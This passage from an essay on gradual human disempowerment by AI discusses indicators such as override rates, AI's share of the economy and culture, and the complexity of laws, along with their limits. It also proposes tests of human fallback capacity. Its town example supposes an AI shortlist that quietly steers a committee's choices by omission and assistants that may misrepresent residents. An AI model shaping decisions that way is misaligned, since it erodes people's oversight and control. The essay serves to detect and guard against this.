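*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. People could do so only if they noticed the problems in time. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including AI's share of the economy, the proportion of popular culture it produces, and how complex laws have become for a human reader.

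Most of these figures can rise or fall for harmless reasons. Councillors may stop overriding a system because they have stopped paying attention, or because it has stopped making mistakes. AI could write most of a country's songs while listeners still decided which ones to play. A government could use the figures to decide where to look, but not to determine whether people had lost control there.

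To measure agenda control, the town could give its committee the full list of proposals in a random tenth of its meetings. If in four out of ten of those meetings the members picked something the system would have left out, the shortlist was probably changing about 40 per cent of their decisions. To find out whether residents' assistants represent them, the council could ask a few hundred residents to answer for themselves and compare their answers with those of their assistants.

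Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For the town, that could mean running the buses for a week each year on a timetable people had written. The waits would be longer and some passengers would complain. But if the staff couldn't produce a timetable, the council would find out while retired planners were still available to help.
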